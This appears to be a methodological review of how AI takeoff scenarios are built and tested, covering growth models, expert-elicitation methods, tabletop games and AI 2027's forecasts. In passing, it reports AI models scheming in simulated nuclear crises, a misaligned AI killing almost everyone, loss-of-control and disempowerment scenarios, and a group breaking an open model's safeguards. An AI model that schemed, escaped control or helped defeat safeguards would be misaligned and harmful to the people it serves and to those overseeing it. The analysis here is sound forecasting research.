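In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, RAND's Tobias Sytsma compares two economies that are identical in 2025. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI can also work and do research on its own, and companies can add AI workers by buying more computing equipment. The size of the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World, so Agent World usually grows faster. Sytsma acknowledges that this is unsurprising and uses the simulations to show how much faster it grows.

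Sytsma grades the inputs by the strength of the evidence, from "well-established" to "pure speculation". Capital's share of output gets the top grade. The number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can support has no direct evidence, and its range spans a factor of a thousand. One AI worker may produce the output of 1 to 10 people, and one AI researcher may have as many ideas as 1 to 20. The year in which AI can first copy itself, between 2026 and 2030, gets the bottom grade.

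A computer sampled 1,000 combinations of inputs and ran each to 2045 under both sets of rules. Annual growth averaged 5.8 percent in Agent World and 2.0 percent in Tool World, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was smaller, at 2.6 points, because a minority of runs grew explosively and raised the average. Tool World grew faster in about 2 percent of runs, where AI workers were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

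The choice between mean and median matters even more for the size of the economy. On average, Agent World's GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times Tool World's, though Sytsma also gives the figure as three times and nearly four times. But a growth advantage of 2.6 points over 20 years makes an economy only about 1.65 times as large. The average is higher because Agent World is larger by several orders of magnitude in some runs, and a single run with a thousandfold difference adds 1 to the average of 1,000 runs. A story about a typical Agent World should therefore describe an economy about two-thirds larger than Tool World's.

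Of the uncertain inputs, Sytsma found that the number of AI workers per unit of computing power best predicted the growth difference. AI's skill at research and the share of output invested in computing also mattered a great deal. Sytsma rates the evidence for all three as limited or nonexistent. Sytsma held most of the well-measured inputs fixed, so nearly all of the spread in the results comes from guesses.

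By 2045, runs in which AIs make up at least 90 percent of researchers have a growth advantage of more than 25 percentage points a year, while runs with a share below 25 percent gain little. Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. The comparison could mislead policymakers because the share of AI researchers is an outcome of each run, not a policy choice. Cheap, capable AI workers produce both a high share and fast growth, so the comparison doesn't show what a country would gain by raising its share from 50 to 90 percent.

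The most important judgment is that AI in Agent World is safe and aligned, meaning that it reliably serves human ends. Sytsma assumes this to estimate the largest possible economic benefit, and then calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for slower growth, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. Sytsma considers this a low bar if the alternative could be human extinction. Sytsma also estimates that bringing AI's self-copying forward by a year is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP. This estimate includes no harm from rushing because nothing can go wrong in Agent World, but Sytsma warns that rushing might undermine the safety that the scenario assumes.

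### Modest, substantial and extreme change

Korinek and colleagues, at the Anthropic Institute, chose their scenarios' inputs directly instead of drawing them at random. Their model approximates AI's effect on productivity as

$$\Delta \ln(\text{productivity}) \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

Here *m* is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, *d* is how often people or companies use AI for those tasks, and *a* is the gain from each use, measured as a logarithm. The 0.6 is workers' share of income. The starting values of *m* and *d*, for mid-2026, come from existing data. The 2030 values are assumptions.

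| | | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Tasks AI affects (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Chosen | Use of AI on those tasks (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Chosen | Log gain per use (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Chosen | Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Calculated | GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Calculated | GDP growth over the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
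| Calculated | Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Calculated | Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Calculated | Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Each of the first three inputs at most triples between the modest and extreme scenarios, but their product rises twentyfold, and so does the gain in GDP. The range of outcomes is wide because every input rises together. None of the three named scenarios describes the possibility that AI becomes very capable but companies are slow to use it.

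The modelers set the scenarios to match the range of published predictions. The modest scenario is close to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the substantial one is close to forecasts from banks and consulting firms in 2023. The benchmarks for the extreme one include Davidson's model and *AI 2027*. The scenarios therefore can't count as independent support for those predictions, and Korinek and colleagues don't present them that way. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say the scenarios are meant to make different assumptions comparable.

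Some of the most dramatic results depend on inputs that are the same in all three scenarios, such as how fast wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive workers' wages adjust immediately, they end up 42 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and only 2.6 percent of these workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of the workers are unemployed. The modelers found no agreed value for this input and chose one in between. A writer could therefore describe either collapsing pay or mass layoffs without changing any assumption about the AI.

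Choosing which runs to name also affects the political message. In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose, so the government could compensate them and leave everyone else better off. A footnote describes an unnamed run that combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's job disruption and a slow supply of new capital. In that run, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. Readers who see only the three headline scenarios wouldn't know that the model can produce this result.

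### How structure limits the story

Changing an input can make a curve steeper or flatter, but only within the limits the equations set. Even the extreme scenario, which sounds like a takeoff, can't produce a singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit, according to Korinek and colleagues. Research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI adds to research only by making GDP larger. This leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. New ideas don't improve AI either. The modelers describe any gains from self-improvement as "hard-coded" into the assumed gain per use. Yet Anthropic tells readers of its public version that the extreme scenario would likely require AI that improves itself, and the model represents that self-improvement only through the assumed gain.

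The four models differ in what automated research can improve.

| Model | What AI's contribution to research improves |
|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Chips and AI software |
| GATE | Chips and AI software, because a richer economy can spend more on research |
| RAND | General productivity, while the price of computing falls on a fixed schedule |
| Anthropic Institute | General productivity, by less than 1 percent by 2030 |

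A run of the Full Takeoff Model could support a story like *AI 2027*, in which AI systems that do AI research build better AI researchers. Runs of the RAND and Anthropic Institute models could provide the economic background for such a story, but not this central event.

Modelers sometimes restrict a model for technical reasons. Erdil and colleagues left technological progress outside AI out of GATE partly because it would often send growth toward infinity, which their method for finding the planner's best plan can't easily handle. As a result, no run of GATE can show AI making discoveries that transform medicine or energy, even though many economists consider such discoveries one of the main ways AI could raise growth.

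Other restrictions exclude reasons for slower growth. A reader commenting on *On not feeling the AGI*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that GATE effectively has only one consumer product. Economists have long argued that when some industries become much more productive, spending shifts to the ones that don't, and these increasingly hold back the whole economy (the Baumol effect). With only one product, GATE can't include this effect between products, though it includes a version for tasks, since the tasks AI can't yet do limit output.

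### What a writer has to add

A model run has no characters, so a writer who turns it into a story has to invent people and their decisions. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed by January 2030, but the model doesn't include a government that could respond. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping these workers' income at its no-AI level would cost about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. They leave open which institutions could do this. The writer has to decide whether Congress passes such a program, restricts AI or does nothing.

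That decision can conflict with the model run. If Congress restricts AI in 2028, companies are unlikely to reach the assumed 60 percent rate of use by 2030, and the growth and unemployment figures no longer apply. The writer would have to change the inputs and run the model again to keep the story consistent. Even without a political response, mass layoffs would probably reduce spending and cause more layoffs, but the model leaves out this effect too.

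Sytsma's model has a single economy, so it can't show countries pulling ahead of one another, stealing technology or going to war over it. Agent World also starts with the safety problem already solved. A story set there needs to explain who solved it and why the solution worked, or readers may mistake the assumption for a finding. GATE replaces competing companies with one planner, so it has no secret projects, races between laboratories or decisions to hold back an AI model. Mowshowitz objects that GATE also ignores regulation, social resistance and the possibility of humans losing control of AI. He thinks leaving out the first two makes the model least useful for working out what to expect if no takeoff happens.

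### The case for explicit assumptions

The modelers acknowledge most of these omissions. They reply that every forecast depends on assumptions and that equations make those assumptions visible. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE, found some of its assumptions controversial but argued that writing them down gives people "a starting point to argue about". Anyone can change the inputs in GATE or the Anthropic Institute's model and compare the results. Korinek and colleagues hope this will turn broad disagreements about AI into narrower ones about a few measurable quantities.

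Someone who thinks companies will adopt AI slowly can lower one number and see what happens to wages. But users can change only what the modelers made adjustable. GATE doesn't accept a positive value for the input that measures how easily one kind of task can replace another, so users can't test whether AI's strengths could readily make up for its weaknesses. None of the three economic models has a setting for adding a rival government.

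Making assumptions visible doesn't always make a disagreement easy to trace, either. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed GATE, found its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median expectation for takeoff, and couldn't tell which inputs were responsible. The difference may come from the model's structure instead, because AI in GATE speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer, while in many takeoff models AI does the research directly.

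Korinek and colleagues also argue that future data will show which scenario is coming true. Their three scenarios start from the same readings in 2026 and diverge mostly after 2027, so current data can't rule any of them out. Later data may still miss an AI that a company keeps for its own research. Such an AI wouldn't appear in the records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, which supply the model's starting value for the tasks AI affects. Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance to a future of this kind, in which AI becomes able to disempower humanity before its economic impact reaches $3 trillion a year. With the extreme scenario's capabilities and the modest scenario's rate of use, the formula above gives a productivity gain of about 5 percent by 2030. That is much closer to the substantial scenario's 3 percent than to the extreme scenario's 14 percent, so economic statistics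 could look fairly ordinary while a takeoff was under way inside an AI company.

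## Scenarios made from expert narratives and tested afterwards

Scenarios built from expert narratives start with the governments, rival companies and human decisions that growth models leave out. An expert working alone usually describes the future they already expect, so organizers use set procedures to get experts to describe other futures.

### Two uncertainties and Delphi rounds

The simplest procedure is a workshop in which participants list the forces that could shape the future, choose two that are both important and uncertain, and give each two extreme values. They then write a story for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) presents four scenarios of this kind, based on AI advancement and workforce readiness. They draw on the views of companies' chief strategy officers and other experts, according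 to the full report, *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*. Four stories are easy to remember, but a takeoff could depend on more than two uncertainties, including how many developers compete, what governments do and whether people can control the AI.

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and give their reasons. After each round, the organizer shows everyone the responses, and the experts may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others. The reasons also show when two people seem to disagree only because they read a question differently.

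In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks, and 214 completed all three rounds. The panel estimated a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organizations took no further AI-specific precautions. The experts rated typical harm fairly similarly but disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes, which matter most in a takeoff scenario.

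The wording of the question also affected the ranking. Overreliance on AI came 8th when every expert picked their top three concerns, but 20th when experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields. A writer working from the first list would probably give overreliance a larger part in the scenario.

### Striking out combinations

Morphological analysis can handle more than two factors. The group lists the factors and the possible states of each, then strikes out pairs of states that it thinks can't occur together. For example, four factors with three states each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations before any are ruled out.

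| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| AI progress | Slow, steady, fast |
| Developers at the frontier | One, several, many using open models |
| International agreement | None, voluntary, binding |
| Public attitude to AI | Hostile, divided, favorable |

Suppose the group decides that a binding agreement can't coexist with many developers, because nobody could enforce it once anyone can download a powerful model. That pair appears in nine combinations, so 72 remain. The group then rules out slow progress with a binding agreement, because governments wouldn't negotiate a treaty about a disappointing technology. This pair also appears in nine combinations, but three are already gone, so 66 remain.

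The two deletions cut the futures with a binding agreement from 27 of 81 to 12 of 66. The second deletion is doubtful because it assumes that slow progress would prevent a treaty, when a treaty could be the reason progress is slow. Readers can spot this problem and restore the six combinations if the group records its reasoning. If it publishes only the final stories, readers will see few treaties and may conclude that the experts considered them unlikely.

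Cross-impact balance analysis, which climate researchers have also used, replaces yes-or-no verdicts with scores. Experts rate how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. The analyst then picks one state for each factor and adds up the scores that every state receives from the states picked for the other factors. The combination is consistent if no factor has a state with a higher total than the one picked.

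Here is the check for one factor, with invented scores, in a future with fast progress, several developers and a hostile public:

| Effect on international agreement | None | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Several developers | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Hostile public | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | −3 | +1 | +2 |

A binding agreement has the highest total, so a story with these conditions and no agreement fails the check. However, the +2 for fast progress reflects a belief that it would frighten governments into cooperating. If the experts think it would tempt governments just as strongly to race, and score it 0 in all three columns, a voluntary agreement has the highest total instead.

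Experts score effects in both directions, so they can separate the effect of a treaty on progress from the effect of progress on a treaty. This takes more work, since the example needs 108 scores, compared with 54 yes-or-no judgments in morphological analysis. But the table records every judgment, so anyone can change one and repeat the calculation.

### Five scenarios with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used morphological analysis for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. Its team began with 25 factors that could change major policy or investment decisions, then kept nine that it considered distinct and as independent of one another as possible. The team turned each factor into a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations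 of answers.

The team set aside the factor of sudden takeoff, meaning a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The team thought a sudden takeoff mostly affected the chance that AI would be misaligned. It also set aside public backlash, which it treated as a cause of treaties and slowdowns.

CFG explains four deletions:

- **Rivalry without automated research.** The team thought the US and China would start an AI arms race only if AI greatly sped up its own development.
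- **Unsolved alignment without automated research.** The team considered alignment less important if AI remained less capable.
- **A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, with no treaty.** The team considered this combination impossible.
- **Powerful open models without large-scale misuse.** The team left this out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and it wanted a manageable set.

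Applying these deletions to all 512 combinations leaves 210. The share without automated research falls from half to a fifth, which tilts the set toward futures that have it. This isn't a forecast that automated research is 80 percent likely, because CFG assigned no probabilities.

The third deletion also makes an unstated assumption. If one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, and the US is less than a year ahead of China, the leader can't be American. But it could be Chinese if "less than a year ahead" includes being behind. Deleting the combination removes that future, which CFG doesn't discuss in its explanation. The pair printed beside the fourth deletion is open models with *inadequate* guardrails, which seems to describe the futures the team meant to keep.

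The team grouped the remaining combinations into ten main narratives. Some had the same opening and split at a later event, so the team wrote the shared part once. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. These two variables help readers navigate the scenarios, but they produce only four categories, too few to separate all five. Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off all have fast progress, and their differences depend largely on what governments do.

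CFG consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government through written comments and online discussions. It excluded people with direct industry ties to avoid commercial influence, but this also excluded people who knew what companies' unreleased systems could do. CFG describes the process as inspired by Delphi, although the experts debated openly. The first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts suggested that rivals might settle into a long standoff, so the final version includes both endings.

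CFG acknowledges that a month or two of AI progress can substantially change the outlook, that some experts couldn't take part fully and that some perspectives may be missing. It also warns that its method may not suit other projects.

### Scenarios from governments and international bodies

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios the office created in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The original set began with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. The office tested each outcome against every other and kept 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so a likely future could be left out because it resembled another one.

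The 2026 version scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and again presents five scenarios. The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though it admits that capability and adoption might diverge. None of the five scenarios includes highly capable AI that few organizations use.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, organized the OECD's scenarios around the pace of progress alone. They drew on published research, expert interviews and trend extrapolation, and concluded that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030. The UK set has no scenario in which progress stalls, because even at its lowest capability score, AI is substantially more capable than in 2026.

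The two groups may disagree, or the plausible range may have narrowed between October 2025, when the OECD's evidence ends, and June 2026, when the UK published its set. It is hard to tell which, because neither group gives probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies this as a general problem, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing their importance even though scenario development has become more sophisticated.

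### Playing governments and companies

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies, and their choices produce the story. Scenario writers, including the *AI 2027* team, use these exercises to explore how their characters might behave.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024 and reviewed them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Two teams represent countries and two represent technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die.

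Players often stole model weights (the files that contain a trained AI) or research secrets, and the victims often found out too late. Countries that fell behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Facilitators gave teams an explicit chance to delay deployment in almost every game. Many players knew the safety arguments, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

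However, the games provide little evidence about the speed of a takeoff, because the designers set the pace of AI progress in advance. They chose a faster pace than they expected in reality, partly to make players take rapid change seriously, though that pace turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates. They also built the game around a race, so it isn't surprising that players raced.

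The 43 games also don't count as 43 independent tests, because the three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions and interpreted the results. They had completed the standard written record for only 17 of the games.

Tabletop exercises also represent people outside the room poorly. One policymaker in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, complained that the exercises usually deal with "a kind of blank human". Using AI models as players would make it easier to repeat an exercise many times, but the models have tendencies of their own. When they played national leaders in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT tended toward optimism and Gemini toward scheming. An organizer who uses AI players therefore still has to choose which ones to include.

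### Turning arguments into a probabilistic model

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarizes a project that broke experts' arguments into separate claims. It builds on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. Each disputed claim is a node, and links show how the truth of one claim affects the probability of another.

The part on takeoff, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, compares the views of the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and an imagined skeptic. "Advanced AI" in the table means AI that can do almost all the information-processing work in the economy.

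| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will feedback cause an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will there be a sudden jump around advanced AI, even without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
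| Will many projects have comparable AI? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree about the explosion but disagree about the jump and how many projects will have comparable AI. The model links those two disagreements. If there is a sudden jump, one project will presumably make it first, so advanced AI is less likely to be widespread at the start.

In the model, an explosion driven by software requires that improvements not become steeply harder, that intelligence not have a ceiling just above the human level, and that progress not be limited mainly by physical processes that nobody can speed up. Suppose an expert gives each condition a 70 percent chance. The chance that all three hold is 34 percent if they are independent, but 70 percent if one underlying belief determines all three. The three separate estimates therefore leave the final probability uncertain by a factor of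 two.

The model simplifies the arguments it connects, mostly by treating intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as a single quantity, and the modelers acknowledge that politics and regulation need much more detail. The first version of the software could accept probability estimates, but the project's clearest contribution was to show which claims depend on which others. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* tries to reduce the manual work of building such models by extracting them from written arguments.

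### Testing a finished story

Once a story exists, its builders can check whether it is consistent, put numbers on its claims, try to reproduce it in a model, send it to outside reviewers and compare its dated predictions with events.

A consistency check looks for events that can't all happen, such as a company using more chips than the story's factories have produced. The tables from morphological or cross-impact analysis can help here too. Passing the check shows only that the story is possible according to the group's own judgments.

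Quantifying a narrative is most useful when experts can disagree with it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for every parameter in a risk scenario. The same group estimates all the parameters, because working on one estimate often helps with the next.

CFG instead uses numbers to make its scenarios easier to compare. The best AI of 2024 had scored 0.75 on a test of AI research tasks, and CFG raised later scores in steps of about 0.05 to 0.1 in its gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in its faster ones. CFG based these increases on the stories, so they aren't evidence for the stories.

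Trying to reproduce a story in a growth model can reveal a missing explanation. Suppose that in the story, AI's research uplift doubles in the first year and reaches a thousandfold after 18 months. In the simple feedback equation, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, so the ten doublings to a thousandfold need about two years. Unless the equation is wrong, the story needs another cause, such as a sudden jump in capability or many new chips. A successful match is weaker evidence than a failed one, because a model with enough adjustable inputs can reproduce many different paths.

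Outside reviewers can find gaps that none of these checks would catch, as CFG's experts did with the arms race, but only if they don't share the writers' assumptions. Checking dated predictions against events depends less on opinion. In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI progress flattens by late 2026 as data and investment run short. METR's November 2026 report of rapidly improving research abilities is evidence against that scenario, so policymakers now have reason to give it less weight.

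### What stories capture and who tells them

The two endings of CFG's Take-off scenario, The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control, have identical scores for automated AI research from 2029 onward, so a growth model that matched those scores perfectly couldn't be used to tell the endings apart.

Stories can also trace how one decision leads to another. In one of Plateau's endings, a company makes a breakthrough, rivals hire away its researchers, and four months later another firm releases a comparable open model. European governments hesitate to restrict open models because their public services benefit from them. A group then breaks the model's safeguards, and criminals use it for cyberattacks. Policymakers can ask what they could have done differently at each step.

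The main weakness is that a small group decides which steps and choices to include, and the same people often help with several projects. CFG's experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland from *AI 2027*, Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, and Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD scenarios. CFG also used *AI 2027*'s projections as a guide to the maximum computing power available. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

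Larger groups can have the same problem. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, 79 percent of them from Europe or North America. They note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Intelligence Rising recruited many of its players by word of mouth among people already interested in AI strategy. Players from the US and Europe often had to portray China's leaders, so the games may reflect Western expectations of China more than how China would act.

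A group is unlikely to question a belief that all its members share, and the belief may never become a factor in its scenarios. Comparing groups can expose some of these beliefs. For example, CFG left public backlash out of its nine core factors, while the Government Office for Science warns that public trust could be one of the most important influences on AI adoption. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams, including some in other parts of the world, to design and run their own exercises so that researchers can see which patterns still appear when different people write the rules.

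## AI 2027 as a case: a story written before its takeoff model

Scenario teams often publish a finished story and say little about how they arrived at it. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with its forecasts and code, and its team has since explained in interviews and online arguments which parts came first. The team also found a serious error in one of its models, so outsiders can see how an unstated assumption entered the model and how much difference it made.

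### Drafts, games and a rewrite

Lifland told AXRP that the first version dates from early 2024, more than a year before publication. Lifland wrote most of it, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and all three then worked on every part of the story. Romeo Dean worked part-time, forecasting computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

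The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with events up to mid-2025. When it reached the end, it threw the result away and started again. It first completed the ending in which the race continues and misaligned AI kills almost everyone, then added a branch in which the leading company slows down and humanity survives.

The hopeful branch took several attempts. Lifland said the team had wanted a version in which humanity would survive even if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but couldn't think of realistic international politics that would allow that long a delay. In the published branch, a short slowdown happens to be enough. Running a growth model first wouldn't have exposed this problem. Still, the difficulty reflects what a few people found believable about the US and China, and another team might have found the delay easier to write.

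*AI 2027* reports that about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed its story. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page instead lists more than a dozen exercises behind the story, over 30 in total, and hundreds of reviewers. The exercise described on that page starts in April 2027, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group chose that moment because it found later events much harder to predict. Players could therefore influence what governments and companies do later in the story, but games with this starting point couldn't test whether a superhuman coder would exist by April 2027.

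### Which forecasts shaped the story

The team published five background forecasts with the story. It had worked on them while drafting the story, but some influenced it much more than others.

| Forecast | Effect on the story |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The team made it early and put the figures directly into the story |
| AI goals | The team listed several hypotheses and used the one it found most likely |
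| Security | It supported the theft of the AI model and shaped details of the cyberattacks |
| Timelines | The finished version came late and left the date unchanged |
| Takeoff | It helped set the milestones and their spacing, but mostly served as a check |

The team could adjust the computing figures without changing the plot, but they couldn't move the takeoff dates without changing it, which is why the later forecasts changed so little.

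The year 2027 was originally Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive work. In 2024, he thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks. Companies had barely begun training AI for those, so a few more tenfold increases in such training might be enough. A very rough predecessor of the timelines model also influenced the date.

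By publication, the finished timelines model and other new evidence had moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but kept the original date because they thought the change would take a lot of work and affect nothing important. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten the story if the model had persuaded them that 2027 was implausible.

Before writing *AI 2027*, the team used a simplified version of Davidson's takeoff model for a practice scenario that it later abandoned. The *AI 2027* story came before its own takeoff forecast, but some of the beliefs in it may come from that earlier model.

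### How a century of research fits into a year

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from the story's date for a superhuman coder, March 2027. A superhuman coder is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder. The AI has to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and the company must be able to run 30 copies for every human researcher on 5 percent of its computing power.

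For each step from there to superintelligence, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra computing power, then divided that time by AI's speed-up of research. Lifland gave AXRP an example from memory: if humans would need three years and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes 0.6 years, or about seven months.

In the published forecast, the speed-up also rises during each step. If it grows by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, the calendar time is

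$$t = H \cdot \frac{1/m_0 - 1/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}$$

where *H* is the human-only time, *m₀* the speed-up at the start of the step and *m₁* the speed-up at the end. When 19 years of human work remain and the speed-up rises from 25 to 250, this gives 0.3 years, the same as the median from the forecasters' simulation.

| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
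| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Together, the steps compress more than a century of human research into about a year. The median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story. The 80 percent intervals were very wide, running from 2.4 years to a million years for the human-only time in the last row, and from June 2027 to after 2100 for the date of superintelligence.

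Kokotajlo and Lifland got the speed-up of 5 by multiplying their guesses about several benefits of fast coding, such as smaller experiments and less wasted computing power. The product was 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and used 25, which two calculations based on small surveys supported. They acknowledged that the implausible 417 was also a reason to doubt the 5. They relied on the method only when its result seemed reasonable, so their prior sense of a reasonable answer partly determined the speed-ups.

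The 19 years depend heavily on another guess. The forecasters assumed that AI would match a typical company researcher after the equivalent of ten years of human research, and the best researcher after five more. They defined the next gap as twice as large and assumed it would need twice as many doublings of total research. This gives 15 × 1.5² − 15, or about 19 years. If matching the best researcher takes ten more years instead of five, the result is 20 × 2² − 20, or 60 years. At the same speed-ups, the step then takes about 11 months instead of less than four.

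### Two curves for one trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two models to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extends METR's time-horizon trend, using an 80 percent success rate. That horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, and their median estimate of its doubling time was 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland thought it would need ten years.

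They also had to decide whether the doublings would speed up even without AI's help in research. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to exponential growth and 45 percent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. He gave the remaining 10 percent to slower growth. Jurkovic gave the same three possibilities 50, 40 and 10 percent.

The table shows the wait from March 2025, calculated with their median inputs. It doesn't account for AI speeding up research or for the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough.

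| Horizon needed | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference delays the superhuman coder by more than two years with exponential growth, but by only eight months with superexponential growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings the coder needs. Choosing the superexponential curve therefore made a large disagreement about the task almost irrelevant.

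Lifland defends the curve by arguing that long tasks share most of their skills. An AI that can do a 100-year task probably needs few new skills for a 500-year one, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many. An AI that eventually outperforms people at every task length would also have no finite horizon. These are reasons to expect doublings to speed up at some point, but they don't explain the 10 percent figure. Lifland told AXRP that the original figure was crude and had seemed reasonable.

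The forecasters put more weight on their other model, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then adds time for abilities the benchmark doesn't test, such as handling large codebases or working without clear feedback.

With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon model gave a median of August 2027 and the benchmark model gave a median of December 2028. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch used their own inputs in the benchmark model and got 2032. If the team had waited for its models before writing, it would still have had to choose among these dates.

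### titotal's critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, examined both timelines models and their code but did not assess the takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied publicly, conceded several mistakes and awarded titotal $500.

One main objection was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity by a fixed date regardless of where it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's median for a superhuman coder was still 2035. A forecast of AI's abilities should depend more on what AI can do now.

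Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, because the argument for such growth is stronger for long tasks. On that view, the nanosecond test was wrong to change only the starting horizon. But Lifland and Jurkovic's original model did not link the two inputs, and Lifland explained the link only in an update in May 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland also acknowledged that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

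titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other only a few months. Six further examples, each with its own argument for how to treat the data, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

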